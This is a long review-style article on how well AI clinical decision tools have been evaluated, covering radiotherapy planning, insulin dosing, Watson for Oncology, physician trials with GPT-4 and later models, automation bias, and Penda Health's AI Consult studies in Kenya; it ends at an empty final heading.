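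These checks are possible because software can calculate the dose to each organ from physics and the patient's scan before treatment begins. The AI Clinician's recommendations cannot be checked this way, because no calculation shows what an extra litre of fluid would have done. A radiotherapy plan can still meet every limit and be wrong if the outline misses part of the tumour, because the software checks the dose to the outlined area. The limits are based on how earlier patients fared, so they predict side effects only approximately.

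*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2021) tested machine-generated plans for prostate cancer at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. It used a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. For each patient, the treating physician compared a machine's plan with a human planner's without knowing which was which. The first phase was a simulation with 50 past patients. In the second, 50 new patients received whichever plan the physician chose.

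Physicians judged 89% of machine-generated radiotherapy plans acceptable and preferred them to human plans in 72% of comparisons, according to the University of Toronto (2021). Planning time fell from 118 hours to 47. But physicians selected 83% of the machine plans in the simulation and 61% when the choice determined real treatment. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that the researchers could not fully explain the drop.

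Some coverage, including Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, treated the drop as a matter of trust. Distrust of AI is an unlikely explanation if the physicians couldn't tell which plan was the machine's, though some may have learned to recognise its plans. The share of machine plans they found acceptable fell only slightly, from 92% in the simulation to 86% in clinical use. Physicians may have looked harder at small differences when a patient was waiting for treatment. Whatever the reason, the simulation overestimated how often doctors would use the machine's plans.

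In UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, McIntosh said that AI "can be better than human judgement" in this task. The study measured which plans physicians preferred, not cures or side effects, so the evidence for that claim also rests on human judgement. This is less of a weakness than it would be in sepsis, because physicians could see the dose each plan would deliver. The time saved is also a benefit if the plans are equally good.

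A few prospective studies have measured what happens to patients. *Recent trends of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* lists the INRT-AIR trial in head and neck cancer, which Sher and colleagues reported in 2023. Doctors often irradiate lymph nodes in the neck that look healthy, in case they contain cancer. In this trial, an AI model helped identify cancerous or suspicious nodes, and the doctors left the rest untreated. After two years, no patient's cancer had returned solely in the untreated area. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the AI contributed.

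### Insulin dosing

Insulin doses are easier to evaluate than sepsis treatment because feedback is frequent. Gottesman and colleagues draw this contrast, noting that a program that manages glucose can receive a reward at every step for keeping the patient in range, instead of a single reward at the end. Researchers can also run randomised trials that produce a result within months.

Nimri and colleagues published such a trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. They randomly assigned 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes to have their insulin pump settings adjusted either with guidance from software or by specialist physicians. After six months, glucose had been in the target range 50.2% of the time in the software group and 51.6% in the physician group. The software was therefore non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Three severe diabetes-related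 events occurred in the physician group and none in the software group, too few to show that the software was safer.

This is stronger evidence than a high rate of agreement with specialists, because the trial would have exposed a mistake that the software and the specialists shared. Time in range is still a substitute for long-term outcomes such as blindness and kidney disease. The physicians worked at specialist diabetes centres, so equal results could mean a larger benefit for patients without access to such a centre, though the trial didn't test this.

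Wang and colleagues later tried reinforcement learning, the method behind the AI Clinician, on hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. In their 2023 feasibility trial, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial showed that staff could use the system on a ward, but it had only 16 patients and no control group. Glucose often improves in hospital under ordinary care, so the fall does not show that the system's doses were better than a doctor's.

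### Cancer drugs, from Watson to language models

Watson for Oncology was the best-known early attempt to use AI to recommend cancer drugs. IBM developed it in the 2010s with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, whose specialists trained it partly on hypothetical cases. It sorted treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid.

Watson's main published evidence was agreement with doctors. In a 2018 paper on 638 breast cancer cases, Somashekhar and colleagues reported 93% agreement between Watson and an Indian hospital's tumour board, the meeting where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment. A case counted as agreement if Watson either recommended the board's choice or listed it for consideration, which is an easier test than naming the same treatment first. The board had also reviewed the disagreements a second time, partly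 because new treatments had become available since its original decisions.

Later in 2018, the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one hypothetical case, the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a patient who was already bleeding severely. There was no report that the advice had harmed a real patient. IBM later withdrew the product. A tool can match the board in 93% of cases and still make a fatal error in one of the others.

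Researchers now run the same comparison with language models. In an early example from 2023, Sorin and colleagues gave ChatGPT the details of ten breast cancer patients, and its advice matched the tumour board's for seven. With so few patients, the true rate of agreement could be from about 35% to 93%. Current models are far more capable and would probably agree more often, but a higher score would leave the same question open.

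When the model and the board disagree, either may be wrong, or both options may be reasonable. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because the guidelines make the answer obvious in many cases. Weisenthal's argument about imitation applies here. If doctors prescribed statins by looking only at cholesterol, a model that copied them perfectly would also ignore heart attacks and side effects. A model that copies a good board could still help a hospital that has no board. To find out whether it can improve on a board's decisions, researchers would have to let its advice change some patients' treatment and compare their survival and quality of life with those of patients treated on the board's advice alone.

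## Experiments on how clinicians use AI advice

AI advice can help or harm a patient only if the clinician follows it. Researchers have tested how well clinicians tell good advice from bad, mostly with written cases. They randomly choose which clinicians can use AI, and each clinician reads about a patient and writes a diagnosis or a plan. Reviewers then score the answers without knowing who had access to AI, so their opinions of it can't affect the scores.

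Some experiments give every clinician advice and randomise whether it is correct. This design shows how much worse clinicians do when the advice is wrong, but it can't show whether they would have been better off without the tool unless some clinicians also work without advice. Randomising access to the tool shows whether it helps overall, after counting any harm from its mistakes.

### Early trials with GPT-4

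Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, picked the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers gave points for every part, so a doctor could earn credit for sound reasoning even with the wrong final answer.

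The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

The doctors in the GPT-4 group may not have seen answers that would have scored 92%. The researchers had refined their prompt and pasted in the whole case with its questions, while the doctors had no training in prompting. Five of these 25 doctors had never used the tool before, and four had used it only once. Some doctors may instead have seen a correct suggestion and dismissed it because it contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

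The same research group found a clearer benefit for management decisions, which often have no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a 2 cm lump in a patient's lung might order an immediate biopsy for someone unlikely to return for follow-up, but only repeat scans for someone with a short life expectancy. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors up to five such cases, revealing the information in stages.

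Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and doctors without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, this time almost the same as the doctors who used it. The scores are low because the rubric gave credit for every answer an expert panel considered reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), explains that 40% on this scale is neither a pass nor a fail.

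Part of the gain came from longer answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, the difference shrank to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). Doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. The model made their plans more complete, but there is no evidence that it made them safer. The rubric did not deduct points for wrong answers, so the researchers analysed potential harm separately and found potential for severe harm in 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it.

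The different results of these two trials could also reflect differences in the information available, the scoring, or the way doctors interacted with the model, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The trials therefore do not show that GPT-4 helps with management but not with diagnosis. The largest gain in the management trial was on its diagnostic questions, where doctors scored 12.1 points higher with GPT-4.

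### The NOHARM physician trial

A newer model also helped doctors, but they still did worse than the model alone. Wu and colleagues, who built the NOHARM benchmark, asked 101 US generalist physicians to write management plans for six of its cases each. Physicians could use only web searches and ordinary references for two cases, had a chat window to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked, including AI, for the other two. The order varied between physicians so that practice and fatigue would affect all three conditions about equally. The software that had graded the models' plans also graded the physicians' plans, on the same severity-weighted scale.

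Physicians scored significantly higher with GPT-5.4, or with tools of their choice, than when they were not allowed to use AI. Wu and colleagues describe the gains as modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below leading models used alone.

Physicians wrote 404 plans under conditions that allowed AI, but they messaged the supplied assistant for only 222 of them, and 29 of the 101 physicians never messaged it. Some of the others used a different AI tool when they had a free choice. Plans written with AI scored well above those written without it, a larger gap than between the randomised conditions. But physicians who chose to use AI may have been more skilled or used it on different kinds of case, so the larger gap is weaker evidence of a benefit.

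Physicians sent GPT-5.4 an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not score higher. The chat transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that physicians left out of their plans. Physicians also thought of appropriate steps that the model had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added all of the model's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the model.

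The grading was strict about steps left implicit, so some of these omissions may be gaps in the writing rather than in the care a patient would have received. But the instructions asked for complete plans, so this probably doesn't explain all of the omissions.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues measured how serious errors in a model's advice affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Between June and August 2025, they tested 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered prompting and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

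Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

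These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read the flawed advice was therefore probably larger still.

Every doctor in the trial had access to advice, so part of the 14-point difference may come from losing correct help rather than from being misled. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), included cases without AI. In it, 457 US clinicians tried to identify the cause of breathing failure in written cases. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, while predictions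 from a model deliberately biased to rely on misleading features, such as the patient's age, lowered it by 11.3 points.

These figures give a rough idea of how reliable a tool has to be. If a share p of its predictions is as misleading as the biased ones, the average change in accuracy is:

Change = 2.9 × (1 − p) − 11.3 × p

This is zero when p is 2.9/14.2, or about 20%. Under these assumptions, a tool that misleads clinicians in more than one case in five makes their diagnoses worse on average. The threshold would differ for other tools and tasks, and the formula gives all missed diagnoses equal weight, whether the patient has a heart attack or a cold.

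### Does experience protect doctors?

Two experiments with medical images compared doctors with different levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the first, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

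The second is *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels as an aneurysm. The last two columns of the table cover those scans.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI finding |
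|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, wrong advice affected the least experienced readers most. Very experienced readers resisted the false aneurysm findings but often followed the wrong mammogram suggestions. The aneurysm figures come from only 30 readings per group, too few to show that experts are immune to wrong advice. A hospital that relies on senior doctors to catch a tool's mistakes should test whether those doctors catch them.

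Clinicians can also be misled by what a tool fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's health service. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and used a test set with unusually many errors. But the effect could matter for language models too, because most of their severe errors on NOHARM were omissions.

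The same review describes an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice when uncertain.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, but doctors can also reject correct advice. To tell how often each happens, researchers need to know what the doctor would have done without the advice. In a breast imaging simulation with trainee doctors, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, even though the trainee could have made the same mistake without the AI.

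Recording the doctor's answer before and after the advice avoids this problem. Suppose two groups of doctors each diagnose 100 cases without advice and get 70 right. A model then gives them advice that is correct in 25 of the 30 cases they got wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers corrected after good advice | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong answers kept despite good advice | 15 | 7 |
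| Right answers abandoned after bad advice | 2 | 10 |
| Right after advice | 78 | 78 |

Both groups improve by eight cases, but they need different help. Group A ignores too much good advice, and Group B accepts too much bad advice. A warning that the model makes mistakes might help Group B but make Group A worse.

The NOHARM transcripts are the most direct evidence that doctors leave good AI advice unused, and the experiments with planted errors show that they also follow bad advice. Counting only accepted and rejected advice would miss responses in between, such as the doses close to the AI's recommendation that many physicians chose in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues.

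### Training and trust ratings

Training doctors to question AI does not always prevent overreliance. Doctors in the Pakistani trial relied too heavily on AI despite taking a 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether they would have done worse without it. Training may also help doctors make better use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent work suggests larger benefits when doctors have had AI training or when a tool is designed for collaboration.

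A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether cues about reliability would reduce automation bias. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average across three language models from different families.

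The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a change to what doctors see on screen can reduce the harm from wrong advice. But the interval is wide and includes gains too small to matter much. Since the treatment group saw both cues, the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. The score also averages over sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the cues led some physicians to reject good advice.

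The Pakistani trial by Qazi and colleagues tested different doctors with different models, so the gain does not mean that cues would undo half of the 14-point loss in that trial.

The models that produced the ratings may also have had an easier task than they would in a hospital, because they were rating recommendations in which people had planted errors. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models may make the same one and give it a green light. But cross-model review helped on NOHARM, which suggests that models' mistakes overlap only partly. A hospital that wanted to use traffic lights would need to test them on errors its tool had made.

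### Explanations

Explanations should in principle help doctors recognise bad AI advice, because a wrong answer may rest on a visibly bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing half of their clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ordinary model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them.

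*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The same review includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated visual explanations highly for clarity and trustworthiness, but the survey did not measure whether explanations improved their decisions.

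These explanations highlighted parts of an image. Highlighting can reveal an obvious fault, such as reliance on a label at the edge of the X-ray, but a model can also use the right part of the image and reach the wrong conclusion. A language model explains its advice in prose, which may be easier to check if it cites a guideline that the doctor can open. But *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping the doctor tell good advice from bad.

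### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's. This should make them less likely to start from the model's answer and look only for reasons to agree with it.

In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (2023), by Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered questions about risk and treatment. They then saw advice from GPT-4 and reconsidered their answers. They were willing to change them, and their accuracy improved. But all of the doctors answered before seeing the advice, so the study can't show whether answering first is better than seeing the advice first.

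*From Tool to Teammate* tested a customised version of GPT-4 in a randomised trial, comparing what happened when the model gave its opinion before the doctor and when it gave it after. The system listed where the two assessments agreed and differed. Average scores were 85% when the model went first, 82% when the doctor did, and 75% with conventional resources. Comparing two opinions seems to have helped. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that doctors did better by going first.

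That trial tested how well doctors work with a generally accurate model, not how they respond to planted errors. Forming their own judgement before seeing the advice might matter more when the advice is wrong, because doctors would already have a better answer to compare it with. Researchers could test this by combining the two designs, randomising both when doctors see the advice and whether it is correct.

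Recording a judgement takes extra time if the doctor has to fill in a separate form. A tool that comments on a plan the clinician has already entered, as Penda Health's does, avoids this extra work. It also leaves a record of what the clinician intended before the advice, which a hospital could use to count helpful and harmful changes.

### How far the results apply to practice

Most of these trials are small, and having few cases is as much of a problem as having few doctors. With six cases, one that happens to suit the model can noticeably change the result. The participants were volunteers, and some trials recruited them through university mailing lists or social media. The early trials also used models that are now old. A newer model may give wrong advice less often, but doctors won't necessarily be better at spotting it.

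The planted errors were also far more frequent than most real ones. Half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan were wrong, and the share of correct first-choice diagnoses fell by 18.3 percentage points, or 183 cases per 1,000. If all the loss came from the flawed half, each wrong recommendation reduced the chance of a correct diagnosis by about 37 points. A tool that made such errors in 2% of cases would then cause about seven more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 than a tool that made none.

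This calculation assumes that doctors respond to rare errors as they do to frequent ones. A doctor who notices one bad recommendation in an experiment may examine the next more carefully, but after months of good advice in a clinic, the same doctor may hardly check at all. The figure of seven could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because a colleague, a pharmacist or a test result may reveal a mistake before it harms the patient.

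Participants couldn't question or examine a patient, or wait to see whether a treatment worked. In several of the trials, they had ten minutes or more per case and no other patients waiting. Interruptions in real practice might make them check the AI's advice less carefully. Their mistakes also couldn't harm anyone, and they didn't have to answer for the outcome, so they might check more carefully when they are responsible for a real patient.

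Some experiments resemble clinical practice more closely. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a voice-based system made suggestions while the doctor was still taking the history. Doctors in that study also showed signs of overreliance on the AI.

Scoring what doctors write may also exaggerate the benefit to patients. At two clinics in Nigeria, academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the plans that health workers had revised with a language model's help. Physicians who saw the same patients in person found little or no improvement, according to *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026).

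## Trials of language-model advice in working clinics

Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic network, has tested its AI Consult tool on real patients in two large studies. In the first, independent doctors who read the clinical notes found fewer errors among clinicians who had the tool. The second, a randomised trial, followed patients for two weeks and found no significant difference in how often treatment failed. A trial of a different tool in China found shorter consultations but did not measure patients' health.

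Most Penda patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers in Kenya study for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then treat the full range of primary care patients, often with no senior colleague to consult. A tool that catches mistakes might help them more than it would help a specialist.

### How AI Consult works

AI Consult, which Penda introduced in January 2025, checks the clinician's work in the background. Each time the clinician leaves the field for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication, the record software sends the record of the visit so far to GPT-4o. The answer arrives in less than three seconds on average. Penda preferred a fast model to one that reasons at length because advice is of little use once the clinician has acted.

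Korom and colleagues published the prompts. Each call starts a new conversation with two messages. The first contains fixed instructions for that stage of the visit, including definitions of the three colours and sample answers. The second contains the patient's data, such as age, sex, any recorded pregnancy, vital signs, weight and main complaint. At later stages, it also includes what the clinician has written since. GPT-4o therefore has no information about the patient beyond what the clinician has entered. Starting a new conversation each time may explain why one clinician complained that the tool kept changing its approach to treatment.

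Green means that the model found no concerns, and yellow means that it found a moderate concern. Only a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then keep her plan. If she changes the plan, the model checks it again.

In one published example, a two-year-old had been vomiting, and a blood test showed anaemia. The clinician diagnosed tonsillitis and did not mention the anaemia. A red alert flagged the omission, with a suggestion to look for the cause, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. In another, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a toddler with diarrhoea, although the laboratory had found no parasites. She removed the prescription after a red alert.

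### Deciding what counts as red

Penda had to define its alert threshold in words. At the first stage of a visit, the instructions reserve red alerts mainly for possible emergencies, such as a severe headache with a blood pressure of 180/110, and for visits with no vital signs recorded. For the clinical notes, red is for omissions that prevent a safe diagnosis, such as not examining the abdomen of a patient who may have appendicitis.

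The instructions also list things that should not trigger a red alert, such as a missing sexual history in someone with a mild sore throat. Missing laboratory results should not trigger one either, because the clinician usually hasn't ordered tests by then.

Thresholds written in prose can contradict each other. The instructions for vital signs classify a breathing complaint with no recorded respiratory rate as yellow, but a later line and one of the sample answers classify it as red. The model may not resolve this conflict the same way every time.

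Some of the unnecessary alerts came from the software around the model. In testing, the software treated acknowledging a red alert as leaving a field, so it checked notes the clinician was still writing. That check could produce another red alert, and so on. Engineers removed that trigger. Penda also added the green tick because, without it, clinicians were waiting in case an alert appeared. Once the tool was in use, clinicians' feedback helped Penda stop it from requesting tests that the clinics didn't offer.

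### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits to the 57 clinicians who had it with visits to the 49 who did not. They give the total as 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. The tool also ran for the comparison group with its output hidden, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

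The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool or that the study involved AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

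| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. By the panel's standard, clinicians with AI Consult still made a treatment error in about half of visits.

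The tool had much less effect before Penda began pushing clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower in the AI group, not a significant difference, and about 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually, and told them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. A clinic that installed the software without a similar campaign might see a smaller benefit.

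Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while in the comparison group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned from the alerts. They may have learned to treat patients better, to write notes that the model wouldn't flag, or both. The tool was running throughout, so the fall doesn't show how well they would work without it.

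The better scores came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, and most of the difference was in visits where the model ran many checks.

The panel's scores can also be used to test the model's colours. The table gives the share of visits with an error, grouped by the last colour the model returned for that part of the visit.

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
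|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

A red alert was a useful warning of errors in diagnosis and treatment, but for tests the chance of an error did not clearly differ by colour. The panel found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick, so the tick was weak reassurance.

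### Judging care from notes the tool helped improve

Ten of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the doctors on the panel, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Both organisations stood to gain from a favourable result. The panel was not told which group each case came from, which protects against a doctor deliberately favouring the AI group. However, the panel could judge care only from the notes, and AI Consult changes how clinicians write them.

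A doctor reading clinical notes may mark a clinician down for skipping a check that was done but not recorded. For example, two clinicians might each check a feverish child for a stiff neck and find nothing wrong, but only the one who sees an alert writes it down. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other.

This bias should be largest for history and examination, where the study also found the largest improvement. It could affect the diagnosis score too, because a fuller note makes a diagnosis easier to justify. It is a less convincing explanation for changes in prescriptions, because these affect treatment as well as the record, as when the clinician removed metronidazole from the toddler's prescription. The panel also found fewer wrong medications in the AI group. The anaemia case is in between, because the note improved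 at once but the child benefits only if someone treats the anaemia.

Penda's campaign may have added to the bias, because a clinician who knows that her manager counts unresolved red alerts has a reason to write whatever clears them. Korom and colleagues also had two other OpenAI models score the notes. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% and 19.1% according to the models' scores, compared with 12.7% according to the panel's. The researchers acknowledge that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people work to improve it. Clinicians had spent weeks adapting their notes to one OpenAI model, and similar models may have scored those notes higher as a result.

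The doctors on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually hides a difference between groups rather than creating one, so it doesn't account for the result, but it makes the true size of the effect harder to know.

In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. Patients' reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they felt the clinic had given them what they came for.

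Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about the AI group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but they found three in which it had failed to suggest a safer course. One of these involved a drug that a woman should not have taken in early pregnancy. Two patients died, one in each group, after the model had returned several red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the alerts. The other, early in the study, was a baby with low oxygen. Red alerts did not always appear on screen at that time, and reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

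### The randomised trial

The next study measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had the tool for one patient could apply what she learned to the next. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

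The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians reviewed each reported event. None of them knew which group the patient was in. Deciding whether a prescription was inappropriate still takes expert opinion, but this outcome depends much less on how well the clinician writes.

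The trial was also more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis, although it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two of the authors, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure in the AI group. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure.

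### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool, but the adjusted ratio favours the tool. An imbalance between clinics can cause this, just as an imbalance in severity can make a helpful drug look harmful. In an invented example with two clinics, AI lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each.

| | With AI: patients | With AI: failures | Without AI: patients | Without AI: failures |
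|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 1,000 | 40 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2,000 | 15 (0.75%) | 3,000 | 30 (1%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 75 (1.9%) | 4,000 | 70 (1.8%) |

Half of the patients in the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients, compared with a quarter of those in the other group, so the combined totals make the tool look slightly harmful.

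Random assignment normally evens out such differences, but the trial had only about six officers per clinic to assign, so by chance some clinics had far more patients in one group. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The statistical model estimates a baseline failure rate for each clinic and each officer, then estimates the tool's effect relative to those baselines. This also keeps a few officers with unusually many failures from dominating the result.

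The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is still rough because the trial recorded only 196 failures, about two per officer. That is too few to show reliably how often each officer's patients did badly. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

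Missing patients add some uncertainty. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These numbers are small compared with 9,000 patients, but large enough to matter when there were only 196 failures. If many of the missing patients had done badly, the comparison would have been less favorable to the tool.

### No safety signal is not proof of safety

According to the trial's abstract, AI Consult "was safe", but the discussion includes a warning that the lack of a difference between the groups is not evidence that they were equally safe. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths) to the tool.

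Agweyu and colleagues also reported that 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94), so the result is compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of these events to a near doubling.

The trial found no harmful events attributable to the tool, but this sets only a loose limit on how often they occur. If none happen among n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n. For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, that is about one in 1,600. At that rate, Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year would lead to about 250 seriously harmed patients. The trial was too small to rule this out, though nothing suggests that the real number is anywhere near that high.

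The calculation also assumes that reviewers would recognise harm caused by the tool. Such harm is easier to recognise when a patient reacts to a drug the tool suggested than when a green tick reassures a clinician who has missed something. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival, the kind of patients wrong advice could harm most.

### How many patients a trial would need

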